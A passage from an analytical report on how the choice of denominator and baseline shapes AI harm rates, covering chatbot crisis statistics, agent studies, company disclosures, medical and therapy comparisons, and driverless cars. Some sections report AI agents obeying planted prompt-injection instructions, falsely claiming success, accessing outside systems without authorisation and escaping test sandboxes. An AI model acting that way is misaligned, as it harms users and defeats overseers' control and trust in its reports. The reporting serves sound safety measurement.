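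These conversions matter when someone compares the ChatGPT figure with a national survey. In the United States, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) asks more than 60,000 people a year about their mental health and drug use. For 2025, SAMHSA (2026) reports that 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted suicide.

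OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week and the survey's 1.8% covers a year, so the figures don't show that suicidal planning is 12 times rarer among ChatGPT users than among American adults. If each week's flagged users were an independent random sample of all users, the yearly figure for ChatGPT would be 7.5%, about four times the survey's. The yearly figures would match if the average flagged user showed signs in about four weeks of the year, but without knowing that average, we can't tell which is higher.

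A yearly figure from OpenAI would remove only one of the mismatches with the survey. The survey asks people directly whether they made a plan, while OpenAI can detect only what users type. Many people who plan suicide may never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI also counts intent without a plan, which the survey's 1.8% leaves out.

The populations also differ. ChatGPT has users all over the world, while the survey covers US residents aged 12 and over who do not live in institutions. Age alone could shift the comparison, since 5.1% of Americans aged 12 to 17 made a suicide plan in 2025, nearly three times the adult rate. A difference between the ChatGPT and survey rates would therefore not show that the chatbot protects or harms people.

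### Which unit answers which question

A developer who wants to know whether a new model behaves better than the old one should count per message, measuring the share of replies that are bad when a user is in trouble. OpenAI's estimate that bad replies on suicide and self-harm fell by 65% is one such figure. This improvement may not change the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent, 0.15%, because that figure measures what users disclose.

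Testing model behaviour doesn't require knowing how many real people are in crisis. Transluce ran simulations with 77 versions of AI models and found that newer ones respond much better to an obvious crisis. That helps a developer judge progress, but a health ministry can't use it to estimate how many people need help.

Grading replies one at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. In most of the patterns of distorted belief that Sharma and colleagues identified, the potential for harm grew over the conversation. A user might begin by suspecting a coworker and end up believing in an elaborate conspiracy, even though each reply goes only slightly further than the one before.

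Conversations are therefore the better unit for judging a product's safeguards. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and it moves sensitive conversations to safer models. To judge whether these measures work, the company needs to know what share of risky conversations they catch and how those conversations end. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mainly assess single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

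The weakness of counting per conversation is that users and designers decide where a conversation begins and ends. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might have one conversation a month or 30, depending on whether they open a new chat each time. If a company starts prompting people to open new chats, its harm rate per conversation can rise or fall even if the chatbot's advice stays the same. An analyst comparing two products, or one product before and after a redesign, should check that a conversation means the same thing in both.

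Public health questions are about people, so a ministry planning crisis services needs to know how many people are in crisis over a year, how long each person's crisis lasts and how many cases are new. It can't learn this from a count of messages or conversations, because one person in a long crisis may produce hundreds of either.

Companies could provide much of the missing information without revealing anything about individual users. OpenAI already counts the users who show signs in one week, so it could also count how many different users show them over four weeks. If that share were 0.2%, the average flagged user would have shown signs in three of the four weeks, and the yearly figure would probably be near the bottom of its range. If it were 0.5%, most users flagged each week would be new, and the yearly figure could be several times higher. Anthropic has called for user-level research,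 and a similar count for Claude would show how concentrated severe conversations are among the same users.

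## Counting per hour, per task or per opportunity

Rates per user and per conversation don't account for how long people spend with a product. A conversation can last a minute or a whole night, and an AI agent can keep working for more than a day. Dividing by hours accounts for these differences, but it has other problems, which safety researchers first encountered in mining and aviation.

### What an hourly rate is for

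In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used past accident records to work out which risks the public accepts. He compared activities such as driving, skiing and using electric power by deaths per person-hour of exposure. Deaths per mile would not have worked for all of them, because electricity use isn't measured in miles.

Counting by the hour also let Starr compare other risks with the risk of dying from disease, which Jordan's 1970 article *Nuclear Energy* put at about one in a million per hour for the average person. Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted his data in *Revealed Preferences* and found such results far too sensitive to his assumptions. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed one of them arbitrarily. Their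 objection to his curves does not extend to counting by the hour.

Hourly rates are useful for comparing people who do dangerous things for very different lengths of time. *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk*, a paper on industrial safety, lists deaths per 100 million hours of work: 40 for coal miners and 50,000 for jump jockeys. Racing is therefore 1,250 times as deadly per hour as mining. But someone choosing between the two careers needs the yearly risk. If a miner works 2,000 hours a year and a jockey races for 20, their yearly risks are 0.08% and 1%, which makes racing about 12 times as deadly per year.

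An analyst also has to decide which hours count. Jordan divided the 2,200 American deaths each year from electric shocks and electrical fires by a population of 200 million and counted every hour of the year as exposure, which gives about 1.3 deaths per billion hours. This is fair for fires, which can start while everyone is asleep. For shocks, an analyst might count only the time people spend handling appliances. If that were an hour a day, the same deaths would give a rate 24 times as high.

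### Planes, cars and the choice of unit

Aviation shows how much the unit can matter. The first column of figures below comes from Jordan. The other two convert his figures, assuming planes average 500 miles an hour and everything else 40, and that a flight covers 800 miles and any other trip 10.

| Way of travelling (1970 figures) | Deaths per million hours | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per million trips |
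|---|---|---|---|
| Train or bus | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Private car | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Scheduled airline | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Motorcycle | 6.6 | 17 | 1.7 |

Flying is about two and a half times as dangerous as driving per hour, five times safer per mile, and 16 times as dangerous per trip. Per trip, it is even worse than riding a motorcycle. (Jordan himself made flying about ten times safer per mile, because his text uses a lower airline figure of roughly one death per million hours.)

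For someone who has to get from New York to Chicago, the rate per mile is the fair one, because the distance is fixed and a plane covers it in far less time than a car. The miles should be passenger-miles, which *A Comparison of Risk*, a US government document, recommends for comparing kinds of transport. A plane carries many more people than a car, so dividing deaths by vehicle-miles would make flying look far more dangerous than it is.

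Miles work less well as a denominator when the risk isn't spread evenly over a trip. Perkins explained in Science News that the risk of motorway driving is spread almost evenly, while much of the risk of flying comes at take-off and landing. Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million departures, but one flies one-hour routes and the other ten-hour routes. Per flight hour, the first looks ten times as dangerous, although its crews take off and land just as safely. Departures are the better unit for comparing them.

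Sivak and Flannagan, who compared the two ways of travelling in American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003), combined both kinds of rate. They calculated an "indifference distance", at which driving and flying are equally risky:

indifference distance = risk per flight ÷ driving risk per kilometre

Drivers travelled about 345 billion kilometres on US interstate highways between cities in 2000, and 1,511 of them died, a rate of 4.4 deaths per billion kilometres. If a flight of any length carried a one in ten million risk of death, it would be as dangerous as driving 23 kilometres on those highways, and safer than any longer drive on them.

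### Hours spent with a chatbot

Two chatbots can harm the same share of their users but have very different rates of harm per hour. In an invented example, each has 100,000 users and harms 50 of them in a month.

| Invented figures for one month | Companion chatbot | Homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per user | 20 | 0.5 |
| Total hours | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| People harmed per 100,000 users | 50 | 50 |
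| People harmed per 100,000 hours | 2.5 | 100 |

The homework chatbot looks 40 times as dangerous per hour as the companion. A parent choosing which one a child may use should ignore this hourly comparison, because the child will spend many more hours with the companion. The homework chatbot's developer could also halve its hourly rate by keeping users for an extra half hour of harmless chat, as with the nurse who talks more slowly. Hours can also be misleading because someone may leave a chat window open all day but type for only ten minutes.

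A rate per hour is more useful for harms that become more likely the longer someone uses an AI, such as lost sleep or a growing attachment. Even then, twice the hours may not mean twice the harm. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, a heavy smoker who smokes ten times as much as an occasional one probably faces considerably more than ten times the risk, while an experienced pilot may be safer than a daredevil who flies for a single hour.

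*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) reviews some evidence that chatbot risk rises as a conversation goes on. Microsoft acknowledged in 2023 that its Bing chatbot was more likely to stray from its intended tone in longer conversations, and temporarily capped their length. OpenAI has said that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In its tests of replies about suicide and self-harm over 40 turns, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew. The October version was more consistent, so the effect of length depends on the model and a developer can reduce it.

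The evidence on people is weaker. Morrin cites surveys that link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but lonely or unwell people may also use chatbots more. Most safety tests can't show whether chatbot use worsens mental health either. According to Morrin, the newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

If later hours of a session are riskier, a single average hourly rate hides the difference. Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful reply per 10,000 hours during the first hour of a session and five per 10,000 in every later hour. Users who stop within an hour have a rate of 1 per 10,000 hours, while users who stay for three hours have a rate of 3.7, the average of 1, 5 and 5. A developer comparing two chatbots should therefore compare their rates for the same hour of a session. Morrin similarly suggests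 estimating how many turns usually pass before the first sign of high risk.

### Agents that do a week's work in an hour

Software that works many times faster than a person does far more work in an hour. If a bookkeeper and an AI agent each process 100,000 invoices, the agent takes far fewer hours.

| Invented figures | Bookkeeper | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices per hour | 5 | 200 |
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 500 |
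| Wrong payments | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong payments per 100 hours | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong payments per 1,000 invoices | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent makes ten times as many wrong payments per hour as the bookkeeper, but a quarter as many per invoice. A company with a fixed number of invoices should use the per-invoice comparison if the agent finishes the work. If the agent completed only 20,000 of the invoices and left the rest for the bookkeeper, its 50 wrong payments would come to 2.5 per 1,000 completed, higher than the bookkeeper's 2.

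The hourly rate still matters for supervision. A manager who checks the payments after every 100 hours of work will find one error by the bookkeeper and ten by the agent, so the agent needs checking more often. Speed can also raise the total number of errors. If the company used the agent to process 40 times as many invoices in the same 20,000 hours, it would make 2,000 wrong payments instead of the bookkeeper's 200.

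Tasks also vary in length, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model the company had trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused internal access after finding failures that its earlier tests had missed. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of an unwanted action in each hour, the chance of at least one is 1% for a one-hour task and 29% for a 34-hour task. A newer agent could look worse per task just because people trust it with longer tasks.

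### Counting only the runs that met the hazard

An agent that never opens a malicious email can't obey it. Counting that run as a success mixes good judgement with luck, or with failing to look. The solution is a conditional denominator, which includes only the runs in which the agent met the hazard:

failures per run = share of runs that meet the hazard × failure rate in those runs

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured both parts. They gave 16 AI models everyday tasks in a simulated set of nine apps and planted up to four hazards in each task. In one hazard, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has chosen, but a friend's email tells the agent to use a different password. For three of the hazards, they recorded whether the planted text reached the agent. The figures below come from runs with every hazard that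 fitted the task.

| Planted request | Runs in which it reached the agent | Failures in all runs | Failures in runs it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user asks to change the task | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| A message asks for a change in an app outside the task | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |

The correction matters most for the unrelated instructions in the second row, where the failure rate almost doubles. Agents fell for these about half as often as they strayed into other apps across all runs, but the two rates are much closer when only runs where the text reached the agent are counted.

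"Reached" means only that the text appeared in something the agent retrieved. The failures also differ in severity. In the second row, an action counts as a failure even if the agent later reversed it, and in the third, an attempted change counts even if the app refused it. The columns don't multiply exactly because each is averaged separately across the 16 models.

More capable models encountered more of the hazards, so a rate over all runs can make a weak model look safer than it is. Suppose a strong agent reads 98% of the planted messages and obeys 20% of those, while a weak one reads 40% and obeys 45%. The strong agent fails in 19.6% of all runs and the weak one in 18%, although the weak one is more than twice as likely to obey a message it reads.

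Neither rate applies directly to ordinary work, because the researchers planted the hazards. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, they also told the agent to read the user's messages first, which probably made it encounter more of them. If one real task in 1,000 contained an unrelated instruction like the planted ones, the 10.2% rate over all runs would imply about one failure per 10,000 tasks, or about ten if one task in 100 did.

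The choice of denominator also affects two of the study's other findings. Lia and Dipta report that the strongest models lose the most when all the hazards are present. The five best models' completion rate fell from 92.9% of tasks to 46.3%, a drop of 47 percentage points, while the five weakest fell by 24.5 points from an average of 44%. But the weakest lost a larger share of the tasks they could do in the first place, 56% compared with 50% for the best.

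The study also found that false claims of success or of actions taken rose from 27% of all runs to 61% when the hazards were present. Among failed runs alone, the share in which the agent claimed success rose only from 81% to 88%, so most of the overall increase in false claims came from agents failing more often.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and deployment. By 16 October, according to a later Fortune article, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many runs, tasks or hours of work these cases came from.

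Without a denominator, the company that discloses the most can look the most dangerous. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect how much detail each company publishes, and it is not evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often.

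Anthropic did report how many runs and transcripts it searched for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of those for closer review because they showed signs of internet access.

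| Denominator | Size | Runs with a break-in | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, as counted in July | 141,006 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 0.08 |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 0.0015 |

The last rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, although its numerator has only one more run. It would be a poor measure of safety because the wider search included training exercises and many tests unrelated to security. Some transcripts are also logs from subagents, helpers that handle part of a task, rather than whole runs. The July denominator is much closer to the opportunity for harm, but it covers runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did.

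The numerator also depends on how incidents are counted. Four of the seven runs involved attacks on the same company in the same test, so Anthropic counts them as one incident. With so few events, any of these rates is very uncertain. Anthropic has published the length of the seven runs, about 10 to 34 hours each, but calculating a rate per hour would also require the hours of all the runs without a break-in.

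Tests that put the model in a tempting situation every time produce far higher rates. Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise that the model could not complete within the rules. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying of the four incidents, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. By design, these rates cover only cases where the model faces such a situation, and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly judged the situation to be fake in some way.

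Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The 39% can't be meaningfully compared with the 4.3 per 100,000, because its denominator includes only scenarios built to elicit this behavior, while the other denominator consists mostly of runs in which the model may never have had the opportunity.

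Rates per scenario are better for comparing models, but even the ranking can depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, the older Claude Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs and Opus 5 in 31%. In a set of coding tasks that the models could not finish without leaving the sandbox, Opus 4.6 tried to leave in 56% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%.

Like the hard tests of chatbots, these scenarios don't give a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulated security exercise arise in ordinary use.

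## Choosing what the rate is compared with

In Anthropic's security exercise, Claude Mythos 5.1's rate of severely harmful actions was 33%, a big improvement on the 82% for Mythos 5. But a company would probably fire a human security tester who took even one such action. The comparison with Mythos 5 helps an analyst judge whether Anthropic is making progress, and the comparison with a person whether the model could do a tester's job. An analyst can choose from at least seven baselines.

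| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero harm | Does the product ever cause this harm? | Almost every widely used product fails |
| The previous model | Is the developer making progress? | A bad predecessor flatters its successor |
| Rival models | Which product should a buyer choose? | All of them may be unsafe |
| A world without modern AI | How much has AI added to the risk? | It gets harder to estimate as AI spreads |
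| A human professional, such as a doctor or driver | Could the product replace the professional? | Many users would never have seen one |
| The help the user would really have had | Are users better or worse off? | Companies rarely know what it was |
| No help at all | Is the product better than nothing? | The bar is too low if users had other options |

Zero is a hard baseline for a popular product to meet. If the dosing chatbot gave one dangerous answer per million conversations, it would still give 60 dangerous answers in its 60 million conversations. Zero makes more sense for harms that no benefit could offset, such as generating sexual images of children.

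Rival models are a useful baseline for someone who has already decided to use a chatbot. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors reviewed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions and rated 5% of Claude's as unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. But no human answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether patients would get safer advice from a doctor.

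Some rates are reported without a comparison. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. A failure rate that high needs fixing whatever the baseline, but it doesn't show that patients would recognise more of these emergencies on their own.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn an everyday idea of harm into a formula. An action harms someone if that person would have been better off under some other action, which they call the default. In simplified form:

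harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

benefit = average of max(0, U(actual) − U(default))

U is how well off a person is. The "max" keeps gains and losses separate, so one patient's recovery doesn't cancel another's death. Benefit minus harm is the average improvement over the default.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%.

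| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

Richens and colleagues compare two treatments with the same survival rate. They observe that doctors prefer the first because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. An analyst can't detect this difference from survival rates alone, and also needs a causal model of what would have happened to each patient without treatment.

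The same gap exists for the invented dosing chatbot, whose users received 600 dangerous recommendations but would have reached 920 dangerous doses without it. The net improvement is 320 regardless of how much those two groups overlap. If all 600 people would have reached a dangerous dose anyway, the chatbot harmed nobody and protected 320. If none of them would have, it harmed 600 and protected 920.

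Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it may want more than the net figure. Richens and colleagues allow for this by giving harm extra weight. If a chatbot harmed 600 people and protected 920, the harm it caused outweighs the harm it prevented once each harm caused counts for more than about 1.5 times as much as a harm prevented (920 ÷ 600).

The expected harm also depends on the default action used for comparison. Suppose a doctor leaves a patient with this disease untreated, although guidelines require treatment 1. Treatment 1 would have saved 30% of such patients, so the expected harm compared with that default is 30%. If a passing stranger with no duty of care leaves the patient untreated, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the analyst because the formula cannot supply it.

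The choice of baseline affects how analysts judge omissions by chatbots. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts while asking for help with homework, and the chatbot only answers the homework question. It has probably done no harm compared with having no chatbot, but it has withheld help that a school counsellor would be expected to give. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the chatbot harmed the user, because they have different views of what help it should have given.

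### OpenAI's comparisons with its own models

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies than the version released on 15 August. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the updated model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and the reductions were smaller: 39% for severe mental health symptoms, 52% for suicide and self-harm, and 42% for emotional reliance.

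The larger falls, measured against the August model, come from live traffic, while the smaller ones, measured against GPT-4o, come from a test, so the two sets of figures can't be reliably combined. If they did describe the same conversations, the August model would have been worse than GPT-4o. For every 100 bad replies from GPT-4o about severe symptoms, the updated model would give 61 and the August model 174 (61 ÷ 0.35). Reports of a fall from the previous model should include a second baseline, because part of the improvement may be recovery from an unusually bad release.

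OpenAI gave only relative falls for live traffic. After a 65% fall, a million sensitive conversations could still contain 105,000 bad replies if the rate started at 30%, or 1,050 if it started at 0.3%. The first result might justify restricting the product, and the second might not. Without the absolute rate, outsiders also can't compare ChatGPT with a rival or a crisis counsellor. The total number of bad replies may not even have fallen, since the lower rate would be offset if there were about 2.9 times as many sensitive conversations as before.

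OpenAI counted a reply as unsatisfactory if it did not fully comply with the company's guidelines, so an unsatisfactory reply may be much less serious than a harmful one. The announcement is good evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved on those of the August version, but it does not show that they became safe.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond a stated baseline. Chen and Alaga's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant.

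The difference grows with every release. Suppose each of ten models adds 10% to the risk left by the last.

| Model | Risk added to the previous level | Risk added to the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 10% | 159% |

If each model raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, each release looks acceptable, but after ten models the risk is about 2.6 times the pre-AI level (1.1^10). A limit of 50% above the pre-AI level would stop the fifth model, while a limit of 10% per release would stop none of them. A developer could get around even a 5% limit per release by releasing smaller upgrades more often.

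Some companies also compare themselves with competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks did so in some form. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It could do this only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and it had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case.

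This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for misuse, because a determined criminal can switch to the least protected model. But Williams and colleagues point out that the criminal may not know which model that is, or may gain more from using two models together.

Comparing a chatbot's harm rate with a competitor's works badly for harms to ordinary users. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations with people in distress, and one replies harmfully in 1% of them and the other in 5%. Together they give 60,000 harmful replies. If the company with the safer chatbot lowers its standards to match its rival, the total rises to 100,000, because its users would not have got the extra harmful replies from the other chatbot.

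Some critics reject marginal reasoning altogether, because it lets every developer excuse a risk by pointing to others who are taking it. If three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster, the chance that at least one causes it is 99.2%. If one company stopped, the chance would still be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

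Courts and philosophers have already considered harms that would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. No single company's precautions would have prevented it, yet courts in some places would hold every company liable. Richens and colleagues discuss a thief who steals a man's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have taken them. To explain why the first thief still harmed the man, they measure the direct effect of the theft and exclude its effect on what the second thief did.

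The best argument for marginal comparisons is that a decision-maker still needs to know what difference a decision makes. If an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, only provides what is already cheap and easy to obtain, blocking it will prevent little harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument but adds that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically. Comparisons may also be the only practical option, because nobody can measure the absolute probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even for routine tasks the right answer may be unknown, so Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, suggest comparing an AI system with the process it would replace.

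The reply justifies making comparisons, but not using a baseline that rises with each release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows one way to keep the baseline fixed. It first estimates each risk without language models, using historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly favours comparing a model with standard tools such as web searches, and warns against using every other available model as the baseline.

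The increase should also be stated as an absolute number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A fixed baseline and an absolute number would together expose the ratchet. But a single company still wouldn't know what to do about a total it doesn't control, which is a reason for regulators to limit the total themselves.

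### AI systems and human advisers on the same cases

Researchers have given AI systems and professionals the same cases and scored the harm in their advice. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* put 50 questions about radiation treatment for cancer to a language model and three clinical experts. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten messages showing symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts and tested AI models and 16 human therapists on them.

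| Study | What reviewers counted | AI | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Potentially harmful recommendations | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* | Harmful answers | 16% | 13% |
| Moore and colleagues | Inappropriate replies | 20% or more for general models, about 50% for therapy chatbots | 7% |

The urgent care result favours the AI, but only weakly. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (1.4% to 5.2% for the AI and 2.9% to 7.3% for the doctors), and the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which makes the system, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the review. The doctors could also see the AI's suggestions, so their rate is not a baseline for doctors working alone.

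The denominator for the system's rate excludes 133 visits in which the system withheld its recommendations because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. If its advice in 10% of those had been potentially harmful, its overall rate would have been about 4.4%, almost the same as the doctors' 4.6%. The doctors might also have done worse on those visits, so the study doesn't show how the two compare on harder cases.

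In the radiation study, the difference between the model's 16% rate of harmful answers and the experts' overall 13% was not statistically significant. The three experts' individual rates were 8%, 14% and 16%, so the model matched the worst expert and gave harmful answers twice as often as the best. A hospital considering such a tool should ask which staff it would replace.

The therapists' lead is much larger, but the AI models in that study date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones respond much better to an obvious crisis. Ten messages are also a small sample, and the marking was strict. For example, a reply to someone who believed they were dead counted as inappropriate unless it told them they were alive.

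More recent evidence is mixed. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, eight psychiatric experts and 14 trainees in simulated consultations. On objective measures of clinical skill, experts beat the strongest specialised medical model by 37 percentage points and trainees beat it by 27. Yet the best-performing models scored higher than the experts on appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96) and expressing empathy. Good average scores for quality can hide rare, dangerous mistakes. The same caution applies to *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), in which people's ratings of AI answers rivalled those of therapists' answers.

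### Counting the harm that AI prevents

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) included doing nothing as a baseline in *First, do NOHARM*. They built 100 cases from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists, and specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Following an AI model's advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were failures to recommend something important, so an analyst who counted only dangerous suggestions would miss most of them.

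Every model therefore did better than doing nothing, but in these cases a doctor had already decided that the patient needed specialist advice. Doing nothing would be safer for a typical cold. Doing nothing is also an unlikely alternative for these patients, since their doctor would have tried something while waiting for a reply.

Wu and colleagues also tested a more realistic alternative in a randomised study of 101 doctors. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, although the assisted doctors still scored below the best models working alone. The score combined missed actions with inappropriate ones, so it can't be compared directly with the 2.9% and 24.6%. The improvement suggests that banning AI from these consultations would lead to worse treatment plans.

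For the public, the realistic alternative to a health chatbot is often a search engine. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* cites a survey in which 62% of Americans who used language models for health questions still typically went to a search engine first. None of the studies above scored what patients find when they search for themselves, so they omit what is probably the most relevant baseline.

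For many people, the alternative to mental health support from AI is no care. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. They knew of one randomised trial of a language model as a therapist, which found that some common symptoms fell more among people using the chatbot, Therabot, than among people on a waiting list. The trial is evidence of a benefit over no treatment, but it excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians checked every message.

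Suppose that 1% of people in distress come to serious harm if they see a therapist, 3% if they use a chatbot and 5% if they get no help. Among 1,000 chatbot users, 30 come to harm. If 480 of them would otherwise have seen a therapist and 520 would have had no help, about 31 would have come to harm without the chatbot. The harm rate with the chatbot is three times the rate with a therapist, but slightly fewer of these users come to harm than would have without it.

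With these rates, the chatbot reduces harm only if fewer than half of its users would otherwise have seen a therapist. A chatbot that starts by reaching people who have no care may later draw others away from their therapists, and its effect would turn from helpful to harmful without any change in its replies. The shift won't show up in incident reports, because they record people whom a chatbot may have harmed and almost never those it protected. A company could roughly estimate the share of users who would otherwise have seen a therapist by regularly asking a random sample where they would have gone for help.

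## Building a human comparison: the case of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a better human baseline than chatbots do, because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. The comparison is still difficult, because a single decision about which crashes to count can make the same Waymo cars look over 80% more dangerous than human drivers or 68% less dangerous.

### Matching the crashes and the miles

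The human and driverless crashes being compared need to be about equally serious. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025, its order covered almost any contact that caused damage. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

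An analyst can correct for unreported human crashes by removing the driverless crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, or by raising the human rate to include the missing crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records include only 68% of them, so the true human rate is the police-reported rate divided by 0.68, or about 1.5 times as high.

Adjusting for missing crashes works badly for minor bumps because estimates of their number vary widely. For San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues gave human rates of 10.5 per million miles, based on adjusted police data, and 65, based on ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment. A driverless fleet with 25 such crashes per million miles would have more than twice the human rate by the first estimate and less than half by the second. The researchers, who work for Waymo, called their comparison of minor crashes inconclusive.

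The human and driverless rates also have to use the same unit. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% more dangerous.

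Human crash rates also vary by road, vehicle, district and hour. The table shows how Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, handle each difference. The IIHS method comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

| What has to match | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police | Crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments |
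| Unreported crashes | Remove minor driverless crashes | Raises the human injury rate |
| Roads | Exclude motorways | Excludes motorways |
| Vehicles | Include all, since passenger vehicles cover over 90% of urban miles | Includes only passenger vehicles |
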